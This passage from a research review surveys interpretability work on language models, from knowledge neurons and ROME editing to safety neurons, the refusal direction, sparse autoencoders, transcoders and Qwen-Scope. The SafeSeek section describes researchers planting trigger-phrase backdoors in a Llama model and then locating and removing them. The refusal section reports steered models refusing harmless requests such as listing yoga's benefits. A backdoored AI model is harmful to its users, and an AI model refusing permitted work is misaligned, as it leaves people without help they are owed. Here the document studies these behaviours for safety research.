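Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers hold the neuron at a fraction α of that value. In practice, they raise the activation from zero to normal in 20 steps, measure how steeply the probability is changing at each step, and average the results. Because they change only this neuron, the score should equal the probability of "Dublin" with the neuron at its normal activation minus the probability with it off. If those were 0.60 and 0.45, the score would be about 0.15.

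A high-scoring neuron might respond to the grammar of the sentence rather than to the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the search with about nine differently worded prompts per fact. For each prompt they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then discarded any that did not recur in most of the prompts. They first set the threshold at 70% of the prompts and adjusted it until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The final average was 4.13 of the model's nearly 37,000 neurons, which is small partly because of how they set the filter.

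The chosen neurons did affect the model's answers. Holding them at zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35. When the researchers picked the most active neurons instead, the changes were under 2%. The neurons for Ireland's capital also responded strongly to web sentences that called Dublin the capital, but weakly to sentences that only placed Dublin in Ireland.

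Dai and colleagues then tried to edit facts by changing the output of about four neurons. They subtracted the numbers that represent the old answer and added eight times the numbers that represent a new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, while the same change to random neurons never worked. They presented this as a proof of concept.

### ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in models that write text from left to right. They worked at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel. One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, later complained that a prominent mechanistic paper had ignored earlier work. Their funders included Open Philanthropy, through a grant for AI alignment, and DARPA's Explainable AI programme. Dai's team at Peking University asked much the same question with money from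 NSFC and another Chinese state programme.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Next, they added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one recorded activation each time, to see which ones brought back the right answer.

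Averaged across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, mostly through the MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up a fact as the model reads the subject, and that attention later carries it to the end of the sentence. Dai and colleagues had found their neurons mostly in BERT's top layers, but they had only examined the position of the blank, so they would have missed a lookup at the subject.

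To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second half of an MLP as a matrix W that turns a key k (the neuron activations at the end of the subject's name) into an output. They search for an output v that would make the model give the new answer, and then change the matrix so that k produces v:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the difference between the wanted output and the current one. C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and dividing by it makes the change affect those keys less.

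A toy example without C shows the idea and its main risk. If the weights W are (2, 5), the key (1, 0) produces 2. Adding (5, 0) to W makes that key produce 7. The key (0, 1) still produces 5, but the output for (1, 1) rises from 7 to 12 because that key overlaps with the edited one. In a language model, an edit about one physicist could similarly change what the model writes about another.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, and used knowledge neurons as one of the baselines. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2 XL, in percent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, so a method must do well on all three to get a high score.

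| Method | Prefers the new answer | Same for reworded prompts | Similar subjects unaffected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Ordinary retraining of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

In the ROME paper's comparison, editing knowledge neurons was hardly better than doing nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, because Dai and colleagues had developed their method on BERT and called it preliminary, but the gap between the two methods is very wide. Because the ROME paper included this comparison, any careful reader would have come across the Peking University work.

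### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues used tracing results, averaged over many facts, to choose which layer to edit, and they took the success of the edits as evidence that they had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether edits work best at the layers where the tracing effect is strongest, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. For each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and tried a ROME edit at each of the same layers.

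Hase and colleagues found that edits were not more successful where tracing showed a larger effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

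ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This alone could have produced the result. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods, a second model, other measures of success, and different tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues tentatively explain this by suggesting that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think researchers learned from tracing that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME does work best there. In their view, tracing and editing answer different questions. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited neurons stored the fact, and they include the knowledge neurons paper among the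 many studies that had relied on such evidence.

David Bau, who co-wrote the ROME paper, seems to have accepted this. He later worked on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of network and cites the finding by Hase and colleagues as a further reason to test edits directly at different places in the network.

### Do the neurons hold knowledge?

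Niu, Liu and colleagues, mostly based in Toronto, raised a more basic objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They ran the Peking University search on grammar instead of facts. English requires "this horse" but "these horses", and the search traced that rule in BERT to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron appeared for every pair of words with "these" or "those".

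Turning off the plural neuron made the model less likely to use "these", "both" or "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that appears more often with plurals but can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar, and they suspected the same of neurons for facts. The effect was also weak, reversing the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

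They then gave ROME two new tests, one with reversed statements and one with synonyms. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". ROME changed the exact statement it targeted in 96% to 100% of cases, but did much worse on both new tests.

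The synonym test seems more damaging than the other. Meng and colleagues had already written that a ROME edit works in only one direction, so changing a fact both ways takes two edits. And someone who believes that Canada has moved its government to Rome could still reasonably answer that Rome is the capital of Italy. But someone who had really come to believe that lawyers treat toothache would also believe that they treat "tooth pain".

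Niu and colleagues built on a 2023 test by Yao and colleagues at Zhejiang University, which checked whether edited models could draw conclusions from a new fact. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that the person studied in Boston. Editing methods passed about 90% of the older tests, which used reworded prompts, but only about 50% of the new ones. Zhejiang has been a main centre of editing research in China, so some of the strongest early evidence against the methods came from people who were working on them.

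The two groups of critics draw different lessons. Hase and colleagues suggest that understanding a model better may not always show how to change it. Niu and colleagues think it will, as long as researchers study whole circuits and not only the MLPs.

### Editing after the criticism

The Zhejiang group also moved in that direction. In 2023 it had released EasyEdit, a software package that lets researchers run ROME, knowledge neurons and many other editing methods in the same way. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), it traced how attention heads and MLPs work together to produce a fact and examined how edits affect those circuits.

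AlphaEdit, from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and the National University of Singapore, tries to prevent edits from damaging other facts. It won an outstanding paper award at ICLR in 2025. The method allows only changes that don't alter the outputs for a chosen set of keys. In the toy case above, suppose the key (1, 1) must keep producing 7. Adding (5, −5) to the weights instead of (5, 0) gives (7, 0), so (1, 0) now produces 7 and (1, 1) still does. But (0, 1) now produces 0 instead of 5, which is harmless only if the model never uses that key. Lyu and colleagues developed the idea further in *EvoEdit* (2025).

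These methods address a practical complaint and would be useful even if facts do not reside in particular neurons. They do not answer Niu and colleagues' objection, because a model can reliably repeat a new statement and still fail to draw conclusions from it. As of 2026, editing therefore looks better established as an engineering technique than as evidence about how models store knowledge. Researchers have also kept looking for knowledge neurons; *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), for example, extends the search to models that handle images and text.

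### Safety neurons and the refusal direction

In June 2024, two teams published papers on finding the parts of a model that make it behave safely. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came from Tsinghua University, and one of its starting points was the knowledge neurons paper. The knowledge neurons method needs a fixed answer such as "Dublin", but a safe reply can take many forms and run to several paragraphs.

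They therefore compared a model before and after safety training. Their training method only rescaled activations, so each neuron kept its meaning. They ran both versions on the same text and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed. To test whether the top-ranked neurons affected safety, they generated a reply with the earlier version and, at every token, replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the safer version.

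Chen and colleagues found that about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total in the three models they studied, were enough to recover more than 90% of the safer version's performance. The same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the lists of neurons overlapped by more than 95%. They call these neurons sparse, though there are far more of them than the four or so that Dai and colleagues had needed for a fact.

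The neurons were hard to interpret. Some of the top ones promoted words about food, others promoted conjunctions or closing brackets, and none had an obvious link to safety. The team acknowledged that it had found which neurons matter but not how they work. Still, before the model began its reply, a simple classifier using 1,500 of the neurons could predict whether the reply would be harmful, with an average accuracy of 79.4% on datasets outside its training data.

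The researchers also offered an explanation for why safety training tends to make models less helpful. Many of the same neurons mattered for both safety and helpfulness, but the two required different activations. When the team gave the shared neurons in the safer model the activations from a model trained to be helpful, the safer model became more helpful and less safe.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in a model's activations instead of neurons. They considered directions, which usually draw on many neurons at once, to be more like features. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at different layers and tokens, then chose the direction that had the most effect on refusal and the least on everything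 else.

In all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, changing the strength of this direction changed how often the model refused. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues treat the result as proof that such a direction exists, but they are unsure what it means, since it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

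The project is typical of the Western safety community. Arditi had no institutional affiliation, worked through two training programmes, one of them MATS, and had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The first results appeared on the Alignment Forum in 2023. The Tsinghua team studied only Western models, and six of the 13 models in the Western study were Chinese, from the Qwen and Yi families.

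Later research has complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that each had its own direction, though they shared a core of features. For example, refusing on safety grounds had a different direction from refusing because a request was unclear. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. Another 2025 paper separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful when it doesn't refuse.

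The search for safety neurons has become more careful too. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, compares every candidate with 300 control neurons from the same model and corrects for the number of tests. It then repeats the search to find backup neurons that take over when others are disturbed.

### SafeSeek and the moral indifference paper

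In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) look for whole circuits instead of separate neurons. The lead author is at USTC, and the others work at institutions in China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, including an academy of CASIC, a Chinese state-owned aerospace and missile company. Their method gives each attention head or neuron an on-off switch, then trains the switches to keep as few parts on as possible while preserving the behaviour being studied.

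Yu and colleagues first tested the search on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They planted a backdoor in a Llama model so that it refused ordinary requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. The search traced this behaviour to 0.42% of the model's neurons. Without those neurons, the phrase set off the refusal in 0.4% of cases on new data, down from 100%, and the model's score on mathematics problems barely changed. A backdoor triggered by poetic style was harder to remove and still worked about 30% of the time on new data. They had planted these backdoors themselves and had examples of the triggers, which someone examining an unfamiliar model would not have.

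For ordinary safe behaviour, the search identified 3.03% of the Llama model's attention heads and 0.79% of its neurons. When the team restricted the search to neurons, it found a set of just 0.32% that seemed about as important. The model therefore has no unique "safety circuit", and the circuit found depends on which parts the researcher considers. Finding one may still be useful. When the team protected the circuit while training the model to be more helpful, the model's safety score on one test fell only from 95 to about 94, compared with 89.3 after ordinary training.

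The citations between these papers are patchy. Chen and colleagues cite both Dai's and Meng's teams, while Arditi and colleagues cite neither the knowledge neurons paper nor the Tsinghua one. The Tsinghua and refusal papers came out in the same month, so they could hardly have cited each other. *SafeSeek* appeared almost two years later and cites the Tsinghua paper and Zhejiang's *Knowledge Circuits*, but not the refusal direction, ROME or knowledge neurons. It cites a good deal of other Western work on circuits, so Yu and colleagues were evidently not ignoring the West. They may have left out the refusal direction because a direction is not a part one can switch on or off.

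The other notable paper from March 2026, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026), is about moral concepts rather than refusal. It argues that language models blur different moral concepts together in their internal representations. Li and colleagues built about 251,000 "moral vectors" from a dataset of everyday social norms, using a psychological theory that some examples of a category are more typical than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They compared these vectors with the internal representations of 23 models and found a poor match. They then used sparse autoencoders to reshape how a model represents moral concepts, and the altered model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on a separate safety test.

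*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), an American study from two months earlier, is more positive. It found that models represent different kinds of moral concern in partly separate ways, and that changing those representations shifts the models' answers predictably. The two results need not conflict. The American team tested whether moral distinctions exist inside the models and affect what they write, and a model could easily have such distinctions without matching the detailed map of human judgements that Li and colleagues used.

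Both studies assume that the parts they found relate to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) develops controls for that assumption, using 14 open-weight models. In each model, the researchers first located attention heads that affect how it completes sentences ending in "is morally". They then compared moral sentences with others that also express judgements but have hardly any moral content. Human annotators gave the moral sentences an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the others 0.2. A head that responds equally to both probably handles judgements in general, or just certain cue words. Niu and colleagues found much the same problem with "scattered".

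## How did sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing reach Chinese laboratories, and what came back?

Tsinghua's safety neurons changed how a model behaved, but they were hard to interpret. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for units that are easier to interpret. Anthropic and other Western groups showed in 2023 that SAEs could find such units in language models. By February 2024, Fudan University's OpenMOSS team had applied the method to a small network trained on the board game Othello.

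The Fudan team faced few obstacles. Western researchers had published their main results openly on the web, partly on LessWrong and Anthropic's site, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) cites work from both. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, so the team could also study a large model without anyone's permission.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a list of activations x from one point in a model, scores it against a large dictionary of features, and tries to rebuild x from the few that score highest:

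f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc produces a reading for one feature. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction x̂, and the two b terms are offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Older SAEs have no fixed k and are instead trained with an added penalty on the total activity of the features.

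Suppose x is (3, 2), and the dictionary contains "France" with direction (1, 0), "Italy" with direction (−1, 0) and "capital city" with direction (0, 1). If the encoder uses the same directions and the offsets are zero, the readings are 3, −3 and 2. ReLU removes "Italy". With k = 2, the SAE keeps the other two features and rebuilds (3, 2) exactly. With k = 1, it keeps only "France" and rebuilds (3, 0), with a squared error of 2² = 4.

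If the SAE also has a fourth feature with direction (0.8, 0.6), roughly "capital of France", that feature's reading is 3.6. With k = 1, the SAE keeps this feature and rebuilds (2.88, 2.16), with an error of only 0.04. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, so it may produce a blended feature like this one even if the model represents the two concepts separately.

### Llama Scope

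In October 2024 OpenMOSS released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. There is one for every combination of the model's 32 layers, four positions within a layer and two dictionary sizes. The model describes each token with 4,096 numbers, and about 50 features are active at a time. He and colleagues compare their set with three Western ones from the same year:

| Developer | Model studied | Layers covered | Features per dictionary | Training text |
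|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) | One, in the middle | 1 million to 34 million | Private |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (closed) | One, near the end | 128,000 to 16 million | Private |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 (open) | All | 16,000 to 1 million | Private |
| Fudan | Llama-3.1-8B (open) | All | 32,000 or 128,000 | Public |

The Fudan dictionaries were much smaller than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but outsiders could use them on a model they could run themselves, and could repeat the training. The team also made some technical improvements. Its version of top-k selection cut the number of active features from about 150 with the older penalty method to 50, without making the reconstruction worse.

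To see whether the features were readable, the researchers gave GPT-4o the passages that activated each of 768 features most strongly and asked it to rate how consistent those passages were. They also checked some features by hand. About 10% had no discernible pattern. This test is fairly lenient, because a feature may respond more weakly to other things, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine weak activations.

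They also asked whether larger dictionaries learn new features or only blends of the old ones. In one case the larger dictionary had a feature for Brexit, and the closest feature in the smaller one responded to historical movements in general. They take this as a sign that larger dictionaries can learn new features.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a model, but not how earlier features produced them. The MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing this. Each passes its input through thousands of neurons, so one feature's effect on a later one depends on the rest of the prompt.

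A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output y from the MLP's input, minimising ‖y − ŷ‖². Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the connection between two features then becomes a fixed number, the dot product of the direction one feature writes and the direction the other reads. If "Dallas" writes (1, 0) and "Texas" reads (0.5, 1), the connection is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, whatever the prompt.

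Ge and colleagues from the Fudan team used transcoders to trace circuits in GPT-2 small. One feature they found is active inside square brackets. An opening bracket switches it on and a closing bracket suppresses it, mostly through the same attention head.

A year later Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the approach to much larger models at Anthropic, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

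ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here a(ℓ′) is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ′. A feature that matters in ten layers appears once instead of ten times, so researchers have shorter chains to follow.

The team then replaced the MLPs with the transcoder. In an 18-layer test model, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. That is a low match rate, although the researchers had excluded the easiest predictions from the test. For each prompt they wanted to explain, they therefore added the transcoder's errors back as separate "error nodes". These restore the original output exactly but leave part of the computation unexplained.

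The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input words, errors and possible outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the connection between the two. If "Dallas" is active at 4 and its connection to "Texas" is 0.5, the edge is 2. If all other edges into "Texas" add up to 0.6, its total input is 2.6, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Finally, the researchers prune the graph, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes can still remain.

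The graph describes a stand-in for the model, so researchers test the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model. The effects usually agreed broadly with the graph.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the joint transcoder project of Anthropic and four other organisations, gives an example of such a graph. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Google's Gemma 2 first activated features for Texas and then features that promote the word "Austin". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, though the graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

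### Why did the model look there?

Anthropic's first graphs treated attention as fixed, so they showed what information moved between words but not why an attention head had attended to a particular word. The Anthropic team acknowledges in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced this answer to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model had attended to that word.

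The solution is to break down the score that decides how much a head attends from one token, i, to another, j. Before a final step in which the tokens compete for attention, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score(i, j) = Σ f_p(i) × m_pq × f_q(j), summed over all features p at token i and q at token j

The number m_pq is fixed for each head and each pair of features. Ge and colleagues at Fudan had used this breakdown in 2024 on a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice, where GPT-2 small predicted "M" after the second "Web". The head that copied the first "M" attended to it mainly because a "Web" feature at the current token matched a feature at the "M" indicating that the previous token was "Web".

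Kamath and colleagues used the same breakdown on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from those heads' input at "Sally", the model wrote a generic aunt's name instead.

Two questions about bananas show more clearly what readable attention adds. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graph traced both answers back to much the same features at the word "banana", so those features alone could not explain the difference. The attention heads explained it, because one group responded when the colour fitted the fruit and another responded when it did not. The researchers turned "Yes" into "No" by changing the colour feature that these heads received. The same heads also helped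 to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

### Lorsa and attention superposition

This breakdown explains why a head attends to particular tokens, but a head may still be a poor unit to study. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that attention has its own kind of superposition, in which one head may do several unrelated jobs and one job may be spread over several heads. For example, "successor heads" turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handle acronyms and copying. They also note that an earlier project had failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2.

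The Fudan team's remedy, published in April 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026, is Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It replaces the few complicated heads in an attention layer with thousands of simple ones, and training makes their combined output match that of the original layer. Each Lorsa head works as follows:

- It decides how much to attend to each earlier token, as an ordinary head does.
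- It reads a single number v from each token, while an ordinary head in Llama-3.1-8B reads 128.
- It adds up these numbers, weighted by attention, to get its activation z. If it gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with v = 4 and 0.1 to a token with v = 1, then z = 3.7.
- If z is among the K largest at that position, the head adds its one fixed direction to the model's activations, in proportion to z. Otherwise it adds nothing.

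In the example, 3.6 of the 3.7 came from the first token, so a researcher can see where the head found its information. For Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa has about 32,000 heads per layer instead of 32, and 128 of them are active at each token. It has eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer.

The researchers also tried to simplify the part that determines where each head attends, but performance dropped, so they kept it at its original size and made groups of heads share it. They acknowledge that this raises doubts about whether each head can be understood independently.

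On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, they used automated ratings to compare how readable Lorsa heads and SAE features were. In 24 comparisons across the model's layers, Lorsa did better in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa heads therefore seem about as readable as SAE features, at least in a small model.

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to several original heads. This supports the idea of attention superposition, but only if Lorsa has found the units the model uses. Because Lorsa has to describe attention with thousands of small heads, it could also have split single units into several.

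In the best example, Llama-3.1-8B was given "36+62=" and used three Lorsa heads to carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads did the same for 62.

He and colleagues report that most Lorsa heads were inactive, which wasted much of the computation. They also failed to find Lorsa heads in different layers that build on each other, although ordinary induction heads are known to work that way.

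In September 2025 the team published a study that tracked features through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. It then returned to circuits and combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models, which replace both the attention and the MLPs of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the resulting graphs have an extra type of node for Lorsa heads. Clicking on one shows the pairs of features that made the head attend from one token to another. In Anthropic's original graphs, that step was hidden inside an edge that could combine many routes through many heads.

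Anthropic had also tried to build a readable replacement for attention. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes "multitoken transcoders", whose features attend by mixing the attention patterns of the model's existing heads, whereas Lorsa learns its own patterns. Kamath and colleagues found that errors built up from layer to layer, so they used SAEs at every layer instead. With SAEs, however, the steps through the MLPs are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt in question. The Fudan graphs replace every part of every layer, so errors probably build up in them too.

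### Where the explanations fail

The joint review lists several failures of transcoders. Error nodes often take up so much of a graph that researchers cannot trace the important circuits. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, for example, but not how it adds numbers in general.

Transcoders can also "shatter" patterns that extend over many inputs into separate features. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this happens because training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometry. The three Lorsa heads that together pick out 36 could be fragments of a similar pattern, though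 nobody seems to have tested this.

Shabalin and Piotrowski, two contributors to the review, later reported a more basic problem in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). In the 13 open transcoders they examined for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were near-copies of single neurons. In later layers, these copies generally accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The other features were much less stable. When the researchers retrained one transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random start, only 9,800 of the features had a close match, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons.

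If a feature disappears when someone repeats the training, it is hard to argue that the model itself depends on it. Some of the unstable features are still informative. When tested on particular two-word phrases, transcoders had a feature that responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons had almost none. But with a small correction, a model that kept only its most active neurons predicted the original model's output better than one with transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, circuits built from neurons were in some settings as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features. In the other, neurons matched learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

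SAEs have also done poorly against simpler tools. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 comparison on 113 classification tasks in which SAEs did no better than logistic regression. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from SAEs partly because of results like these.

### Qwen-Scope

Some of these failures matter less to a developer who wants a better model than to someone who wants to know what a model is doing. A feature that is partly an artefact of training can still help to fix a bug. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, takes this practical approach and argues that researchers have mostly used SAEs to inspect models after the fact and should start using them to develop models.

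The release contains 14 groups of SAEs, covering every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Each SAE has between 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. The largest model has 35 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the one Fudan studied. The team describes four kinds of use.

The simplest is steering, in which developers add a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model runs. In one case, a Qwen model slipped into Chinese when responding to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the model stayed in English. In another, steering with a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. Both examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how often steering succeeds.

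The team also used SAEs to check benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, for repetitive questions. This avoided the expense of running many models on each test. The team recorded which features each question activated. If a few questions activate most of the features that the whole test does, the rest probably add little. Across 17 benchmarks, this measure of redundancy agreed well (a rank correlation of about 0.85) with a direct measure based on how few questions were needed to rank 26 versions of a model correctly.

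The same records can show how far two benchmarks overlap. Of the features activated by GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, 63% also appeared for the harder MATH benchmark, while only 10% of MATH's features appeared for GSM8K. The Qwen team concludes that developers who use MATH can safely drop GSM8K, but that seems too strong, since more than a third of GSM8K's features were missing from MATH. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap had a correlation of 0.68 with how similarly models scored on the two tests, or 0.76 after the team adjusted for general ability. Overlap can therefore help developers choose which benchmarks to examine, but it is hardly precise enough to justify dropping one.

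Another use is classifying data. To detect toxic text in 13 languages, the team took 4,000 examples per language and scored each feature by how much more often it was active on toxic examples than on clean ones. A feature active on 80% of the toxic examples and 5% of the clean ones would score 0.75. The classifier flags a text if any of the few top-scoring features is active anywhere in it, and needs no further training.

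In English, the best layers gave an F1 score above 0.90 on new examples. F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Features found in English also worked in many other languages, especially in the larger of the two models tested. Developers can trace each flag to a feature and a word, which is an advantage over an ordinary classifier. But given the comparison with logistic regression, there is no reason to assume this method is also more accurate.

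The last uses are in training. To stop models from mixing languages, the team added a penalty for activating features of the wrong language. Endless repetition is too rare for ordinary training to correct efficiently, so the team strengthened features linked to repetition to make the model produce bad examples, then used reinforcement learning to discourage them. The team also used descriptions of selected features to write new examples for safety training.

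Anthropic's researchers wanted to find out whether a model that behaved well did so for the right reasons. The Qwen team mentions auditing among its aims, and its work on toxicity and safety training is safety work of a kind, but none of its four uses involves looking for deception or hidden aims. Using features in training can even make it harder to check a model's reasons. If developers train a model to keep a certain feature inactive, it may learn to produce the same behaviour in another way, and the feature then becomes a less reliable sign of what the model is doing. This would matter far more for dishonesty than for stray Chinese words, which anyone can see in the output.

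Qwen-Scope is also less open than Llama Scope in that its team trained it on Alibaba's private data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a rival set of autoencoders for Qwen3 models, trained on public text. This set covers the versions tuned to follow instructions, which are closer to what people use, whereas all but one of the models Qwen-Scope covers are base models.

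### What came back to the West

The clearest example of work coming back from China is a tool on Neuronpedia, an American website where people can explore the insides of models. In April 2026 the site began to offer graphs from the Fudan team in Shanghai. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced them as an extension of Anthropic's circuit tracing and illustrated them with the Dallas and Austin prompt. Visitors can now apply the extended method to a model made in Hangzhou. The Qwen team also released its SAEs on Hugging Face, an American site, and on the Chinese site ModelScope.

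Citations are patchier. Kamath and colleagues say the closest work to theirs broke down attention scores and analysed them with transcoder graphs, using a well-known task in which a model must decide which of two people receives an object. Ge and colleagues did this at Fudan, so Anthropic's researchers very probably knew their paper and gave it a prominent place.

Credit for the transcoder is harder to assign. Ge and colleagues at Fudan presented it as a new method in May 2024, and Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda posted a paper on the same idea a month later. In the Lorsa paper, He and colleagues cite both, along with an Anthropic note from January 2024. Ameisen and colleagues credit the core logic of their graphs to Dunefsky's team, and Shabalin and Piotrowski cite only that team when they introduce transcoders. Ge and colleagues can reasonably claim a share of the credit,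 but not sole invention.

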